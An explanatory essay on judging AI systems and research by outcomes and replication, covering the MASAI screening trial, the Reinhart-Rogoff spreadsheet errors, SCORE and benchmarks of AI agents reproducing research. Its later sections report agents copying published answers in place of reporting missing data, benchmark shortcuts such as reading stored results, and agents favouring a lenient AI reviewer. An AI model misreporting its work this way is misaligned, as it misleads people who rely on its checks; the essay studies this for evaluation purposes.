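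Researchers can test an AI system in the same way, without examining how it reaches its answers. The largest such test in breast screening is MASAI, a Swedish trial. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues report its final results for 105,934 women in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The researchers assigned the women at random to two groups between April 2021 and December 2022. In the control group, two radiologists read each X-ray. In the other group, an AI system marked suspicious areas and gave each woman a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the X-rays of women who scored 1 to 9, and two read those of women who scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*.

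The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's final screening. Counting these is a better test than counting the cancers found at screening, because some of those might never have caused harm. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without it, or about 82 cases compared with 93.

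This difference could be luck, since the 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. News reports such as ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless described it as a 12% reduction. The trial had the more modest aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more. The researchers had decided in advance to accept AI-supported screening if they could do that, and they narrowly did. Choosing that limit was a medical and ethical judgement about how many missed cancers would be tolerable in return for less work.

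Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening cut radiologists' reading work by 44% and found 29% more cancers. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening caught, rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. However, sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more cancers, even harmless ones. The published rates imply that screening found about 338 cancers with AI and 262 without. If the number of interval cancers, those diagnosed between screenings, had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to about 78%. The trial gives good evidence that hospitals can save work without missing many more cancers, but it did not measure whether fewer women die.

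In a smaller trial from 2025, researchers at Dartmouth College tested Therabot, a chatbot that offers psychological treatment, on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They assigned some to use it for four weeks and others to a waiting list. Among those with depression, symptom scores fell by about six points with Therabot and by less than three on the waiting list. But participants knew which group they were in and rated their own symptoms, so the trial can't separate the effect of Therabot's treatment from the effect of receiving attention. A comparison with another chatbot might have separated the two.

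Many evaluations of medical AI systems have doctors grade the answers instead of measuring what happens to patients. This makes sense as a first step because it is quick, puts no patient at risk, and can catch dangerous advice before anyone follows it. But it is still expert inspection, so the grades can be no more accurate than the doctors' beliefs. If an AI system in 1988 had recommended flecainide for irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, many cardiologists might have marked the answer correct.

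OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, used both expert review and patient outcomes to evaluate an AI assistant for clinicians in a 2025 study of about 40,000 visits. Doctors who graded a sample of the records found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant than among those who didn't. Patients' reports of whether they felt better did not differ significantly between the two groups. Avoiding the errors may still have helped patients, but most people who visit a clinic recover anyway, so detecting a small benefit would take many more patients. The doctors' grades alone could not establish that patients were better off.

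### Waiting for the result

In February 2018, New York published its report on operations from December 2012 to November 2015, so the newest results were more than two years old. Old figures still have some value. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* found that patients who picked a top performer from the latest available report were about half as likely to die as those who picked one from the bottom quarter. The delay is a bigger problem with AI systems because companies replace them often. *The Lancet* published MASAI's final results in January 2026, nearly five years after the first women joined. A hospital that buys a newer version of the AI system has to decide whether those results still apply.

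Statisticians can shorten the wait by updating the comparison after every operation instead of once a year. Even then, the count changes only when patients die. CAST revealed the danger of two drugs after 63 people taking them had died, about 37 more than the placebo group's death rate would predict.

Some harms are too rare for such a trial to detect. If a treatment raised the risk of a fatal reaction from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000, a randomised trial would need about 185,000 people in each group to show the increase by the same standards as in the surgeon example. That is more than three times as many as MASAI had. Trials can also miss harms that appear after follow-up ends. CAST followed its patients for ten months on average, and MASAI counted interval cancers for up to two years after a woman's last screening. If AI-supported screening misses a slow-growing tumour that causes no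 symptoms for five years, the trial's results won't include it.

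## Repeating an analysis to see if the result holds

A trial like MASAI takes years, but anyone who has a study's data can repeat the calculations in days. In a 2010 paper on 20 rich countries since 1946, the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff reported that when a country's public debt exceeded 90% of its annual output, its economy shrank by 0.1% a year on average. According to LSE's *Public debt, GDP growth and austerity*, the paper became an important argument for austerity, and policymakers such as George Osborne, the British Chancellor, often cited it.

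Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, repeatedly tried and failed to get the same figure. According to the World Economic Forum's *A brief guide to the Reinhart-Rogoff discussion* (2013), one of his teachers, Robert Pollin, assumed Herndon was wrong and pressed him for about a month before believing him. In April 2013, Reinhart and Rogoff sent Herndon their spreadsheet, which explained the difference. In *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?*, Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) put average growth in these high-debt years at 2.2%, not −0.1%.

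### Three faults in one spreadsheet

Ten of the 20 countries had debt above 90% at some point. The table gives each country's average growth in those years and the figure Reinhart and Rogoff used for it in their average.

| Country | High-debt years | Average growth | Figure used in 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 5 | 3.8% | None |
| Belgium | 25 | 2.6% | None |
| Canada | 5 | 3.0% | None |
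| Greece | 19 | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| Ireland | 7 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Italy | 10 | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Japan | 11 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| New Zealand | 5 | 2.6% | −7.9% |
| United Kingdom | 19 | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| United States | 4 | −2.0% | −2.0% |

The first fault was that the formula that averaged the countries stopped five rows early and left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. Belgium was the only one of the five with any high-debt years in the spreadsheet's data.

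The second fault was that Reinhart and Rogoff had left out the first years after the war for Australia, Canada and New Zealand. That removed four of New Zealand's five high-debt years and left only 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6% (miscopied as 7.9%).

The third was the weighting. Reinhart and Rogoff averaged each country's years and then gave every country the same weight, so one bad year in New Zealand counted as much as 19 years in the United Kingdom. Herndon and his teachers weighted every year equally.

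The country averages show how much each correction changes the result.

| Correction | Average growth |
|---|---|
| None | −0.1% |
| Range error only | 0.3% |
| Missing years only | 1.4% |
| Weighting only | 1.7% |
| Range error and missing years | 1.9% |
| All three | 2.2% |

The separate effects add up to more than the total because each correction reduces the influence of the same year in New Zealand.

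A novice with the spreadsheet could have found the range error, because clicking on the cell highlights the rows that the formula covers, and five countries lie outside them. The range error is famous, but it did the least harm of the mistakes. A novice could also have noticed the blank cells for the missing years, but would have needed to know the historical sources to judge whether there was a good reason to leave those years out.

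Choosing a weighting requires judgement in economics and statistics. Counting every year equally uses all the evidence, but the United Kingdom's 19 years are too alike to be 19 independent tests of the effect of debt. Reinhart and Rogoff admitted the range error but defended their weighting. Herndon and his teachers called the weighting "unconventional" in their working paper and "inappropriate" in the journal version (Herndon and colleagues, 2013). The choice matters less once the other two faults are corrected, because either weighting then gives growth of about 2%.

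### Same data or new data

Rerunning Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet gives −0.1% every time, so their result was reproducible in that narrow sense. Herndon found the faults by first trying to calculate the figure himself and then reading the formulas.

PAA's *Collection of Papers Reporting SCORE Outcomes* (2026) lists three ways to repeat a study. Reproduction repeats the analysis on the same data, replication uses new data, and a robustness test applies a different analysis to the same data, as Herndon did when he changed the weights. Researchers use these terms inconsistently, and Herndon and his teachers called their work a replication although they collected no new data.

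The first large replication project to attract wide attention was in psychology. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a group of about 270 researchers, reported the results of repeating 100 published experiments. Of the original studies, 97% had found a statistically significant effect, but only 36% of the replications did. The effects in the replications were, on average, about half as large.

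The largest project so far is SCORE, which DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, funded from 2019. DARPA wanted software that would give each finding a confidence score at least as reliable as the best expert judgement, so that defence staff who can't judge research themselves could quickly see how far to trust the finding (Social Science Space, 2019). The researchers first had to find out which findings held up. The project grew to 865 researchers, who analysed 3,900 papers from 2009 to 2018 in fields such as economics, criminology and psychology (The New York Times, 2026).

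They tried to replicate claims from 164 of these papers and succeeded for about half. PAA also reports that human experts predicted with reasonable accuracy which replications would succeed. Such predictions are useful to someone who can consult these experts, but she would again be relying on expert opinion.

### What counts as success

The share of replications that succeed depends on how success is defined. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) applied 13 criteria to the SCORE replications. The success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%, with a median of 49.3%.

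For example, suppose a study compares 50 students who took a revision course with 50 who didn't, and finds that the course raised exam marks by 5 points. A replication with 200 students in each group finds a rise of 1.5 points. If marks have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.1 to 8.9 points in the original and from −0.5 to 3.5 in the replication. The table shows how the course result fares on four criteria for replication. It also gives the share of the 100 psychology studies that met each criterion, excluding any for which the Open Science Collaboration couldn't calculate it.

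| Criterion | The revision course | Psychology studies |
|---|---|---|
| The replication finds a significant effect in the same direction | Fails | 36% |
| The replicators judge that they found the same thing | Depends on the person | 39% |
| The original estimate lies within the replication's confidence interval | Fails | 47% |
| The two sets of data combined show a significant effect | Passes, at 2.2 points | 68% |

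Each criterion suits a different purpose. A head teacher deciding whether to pay for the course needs to know whether it adds 5 points or 1.5, but a psychologist testing a theory may care only whether it helps at all. Combining the data is the most lenient of the four criteria because it includes the original result, which journals may have published only because it was large.

The first criterion can be too strict. Replicators often recruit enough people to have a 90% chance of detecting an effect as large as the published one. If the true effect is half that size, their chance of detecting it is only about 37%, so most such replications would fail the criterion even though the effect is real. Tyner and colleagues expected effects to shrink somewhat because SCORE replicated only positive results. Choosing studies for their positive results also favors those in which luck inflated the effect,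 as in regressional Goodhart.

Replicators also have to decide what counts as the same study. If the original study surveyed American voters about the 2012 election, they must choose whether to ask about 2012 again or about a more recent election. Someone who doesn't know the theory behind the study can't tell which election would test it.

### What an exact match leaves unchecked

Reproduction involves fewer such choices, but it also establishes less. Western University's *Can Published Findings Be Reproduced?* distinguishes the accuracy of a paper's numbers from questions such as whether its methods are sound and its measures valid. SCORE's researchers found that readers can't assume even the numbers are accurate.

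Even when the numbers match, the study's design may be wrong. Herndon's corrected figures show average growth of 3.2% when debt is between 60% and 90% of output, and 2.2% when it is above 90%. Debt may slow growth, but a recession also raises debt relative to output, because output falls while governments borrow more. Repeating the calculation can't show which explanation is right.

Repeating an analysis also does not reveal that its measure was poorly chosen. An analysis showing that flecainide suppresses irregular heartbeats would have given the same result when repeated, even though the drug was killing patients.

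An analysis of invented data can also be reproduced perfectly. A 2012 paper reported that drivers gave an insurer more honest mileage figures when they signed the form at the top instead of the bottom. After the data became public, anyone could repeat the analysis and find the effect. In 2021 the bloggers at Data Colada pointed out that the distances driven were spread evenly between 0 and 50,000 miles, so about as many people had driven 45,000 miles as 15,000. They concluded that someone had fabricated the data, and the journal retracted the paper. Anyone who drives could see that this pattern is implausible, but only after plotting the distances, and the published analysis gave no reason to plot them.

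### AI systems that repeat other people's analyses

Reproducing a paper can take days, so researchers have tested whether AI systems can do it. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 288 researchers formed 103 teams. The organisers randomly assigned each team to be human-only, AI-assisted or AI-led. Each team tried to reproduce results published in leading social science journals, find errors in the code and propose robustness tests.

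| Team | Results reproduced | Major errors found |
|---|---|---|
| People only | 94% | Most |
| People using ChatGPT | 91% | Fewer |
| ChatGPT with minimal human guidance | 37% | Fewest |

In an earlier version, *Comparing Human-Only, AI-Assisted, and AI-Led Teams on Assessing Research Reproducibility*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2025) reported that teams assisted by ChatGPT found 0.4 more major errors per team than AI-led teams. ChatGPT hardly affected whether people could reproduce a number, but people who used it found fewer of the mistakes behind the numbers than people who worked without it. The ChatGPT users may have read the code less closely, though the experiment doesn't establish the reason.

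The 37% is now out of date. Brodeur and colleagues published their working paper in early 2025, when ChatGPT was much less able to run and repair code by itself. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings*, Alizadeh, Mosleh and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Code with Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3-Codex. They gave both agents the data and code from 54 papers, with names and titles removed, and asked for 221 specific results. Claude Code got 93.4% of the results right and Codex 62.1%. Claude Code got every result right for 78% of the papers, and Codex for 36%.

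These rates are not directly comparable with Brodeur's because Alizadeh and colleagues included only results that people had already obtained three times from the same files, except in ten tasks where data or code was missing. For those ten, the right answer was that nobody could reproduce the result, and both agents recognised this every time.

Alizadeh and colleagues then also gave the agents the published papers. Accuracy rose slightly overall, but on the ten impossible tasks it fell to 63.3% for Claude Code and 90% for Codex. The agents sometimes copied the answer from the paper instead of reporting that the data were missing. When the instructions also encouraged the agents to try other defensible methods and choose the result closest to the paper's, accuracy on these tasks was 70% for Claude Code and 60% for Codex. There were only ten of these tasks, each run three times, but the failure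 resembles what happens when a producer can see a test's expected results.

Someone who asks an AI system to check a paper should withhold the paper's results and compare the numbers herself. The comparison requires no expertise beyond knowing which numbers in the output correspond to which in the paper.

### Benchmarks for reproducing and rebuilding research

CORE-Bench, a 2024 benchmark, tests whether agents can rerun published research. At its hardest level, an agent receives a paper's code, data and basic notes, and has to install the right software, run the analysis and answer questions about the output. Alizadeh and colleagues cite 19% as the best score at the benchmark's release, and *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) gives 33.3% for GPT-4.1. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) report that one agent now solves all 39 tasks of a corrected version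 and several others solve 38.

The original version needed correcting because its 45 tasks contained 15 errors, like wrong expected answers, and 20 of the tasks let an agent take a shortcut, such as reading a result already stored in the files. Nadgir and colleagues explain that these faults were hard to notice while agents were too weak to reach them.

Nadgir and colleagues also had five people reproduce results from 20 papers, sometimes with an agent and sometimes alone. Working alone took 2.11 times as long. In 19 of the 25 sessions with an agent, the agent did everything after the initial set-up. The five participants were experienced data scientists and co-wrote the study, so they may have favoured the agent without meaning to. The study also had no independently verified answers to check the results against. It therefore shows that agents save time, but not that a person using one would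 notice a fault like the weighting in Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet. Nadgir and colleagues add that people who do the work by hand gain an understanding of the data and code.

An agent's confidence in its results is little help in deciding which ones to check. In repeated CORE-Bench runs, agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance.

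*PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) is harder because agents have to write the code themselves, rebuilding 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. To measure how much of each paper an agent had rebuilt, Starace and colleagues worked with the papers' original authors to divide the work into 8,316 separately graded items, about 416 per paper.

*What Makes AI Research Replicable?* (2025) describes how an AI model grades agents on a lighter version of the benchmark. The model marks each item as met or not met, and the score is the weighted share of items met. For example, writing the method might count for half the grade, and running it and matching the results for a quarter each. An agent that meets six of ten equally weighted items on the method and runs it successfully, but gets the wrong results, would then score 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.25 = 55%. The best agent in 2025 averaged 21.0%.

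The AI grader needs far less expertise than the people who wrote the items. For each paper, someone who had done the research listed hundreds of details that matter, so that a model could look for them one at a time. They could do this only because the research was already finished, so no such list exists for a question that nobody has answered.

### Unpublished questions and the people who had answered them

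In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions whose answers were not yet public. They took the main question from each of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power to write a paper on each question. The original papers' lead authors then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would.

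The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments. Kirgis and colleagues intervened only to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. They found no significant reward hacking, and the agents provided a single script to reproduce all their results. Even so, the reviewers gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

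The first question was whether small changes to a language model's weights could control its personality. The agent trained models on text typical of a trait, such as formality, and then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it. The reviewer, David Africa, called this measure weak and potentially circular. A model trained on text full of "furthermore" will use "furthermore" more often, whether or not it has become more formal overall. Rerunning the script would give the same count, so it wouldn't resolve this problem. Africa also objected that the agent seemed to have hand-picked its five main traits, and that the results didn't extend when it tried ten.

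The second question was about models that make predictions from tables of data. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when such a model became less accurate on new data, before anyone knew the right answers. It tried six approaches in the first 14 hours and rejected them all. With about 110 hours left, it settled on the argument that no signal inside the model could do better than existing methods. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this "a huge leap". The agent also proposed an alarm that used only the model's predictions, but Nguyen recognised it as a method others had already published.

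A careful reader without training could have objected that six failures don't prove something impossible, but she would have been much less likely to know that the proposed alarm was not new. If she had relied only on rerunning the script, she would have seen that the numbers matched and found no reason to reject either paper.

Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers knew that an AI system had written the work. Each had also already answered the question in his own way, which may have made him less receptive to another approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI systems will soon improve themselves without limit. When they reran the second question with GPT-5.6 Sol, it failed in similar ways, though it found real data to test its ideas on. They have not yet tested stronger models.

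Ordinary peer review might not have been a better test. NeurIPS has twice had two committees judge the same papers, and Kirgis and colleagues cite the finding that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second round.

The agents also had AI reviewers, which raised many of the same objections as Africa and Nguyen. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about 15 rounds. In response, the agents added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of starting again. They also gave too much weight to the most lenient outside tool, which had recommended accepting early drafts. Kirgis and colleagues can't yet tell how good the stricter AI reviewers are, because both papers deserved rejection and a reviewer that rejects everything would have been right both times.
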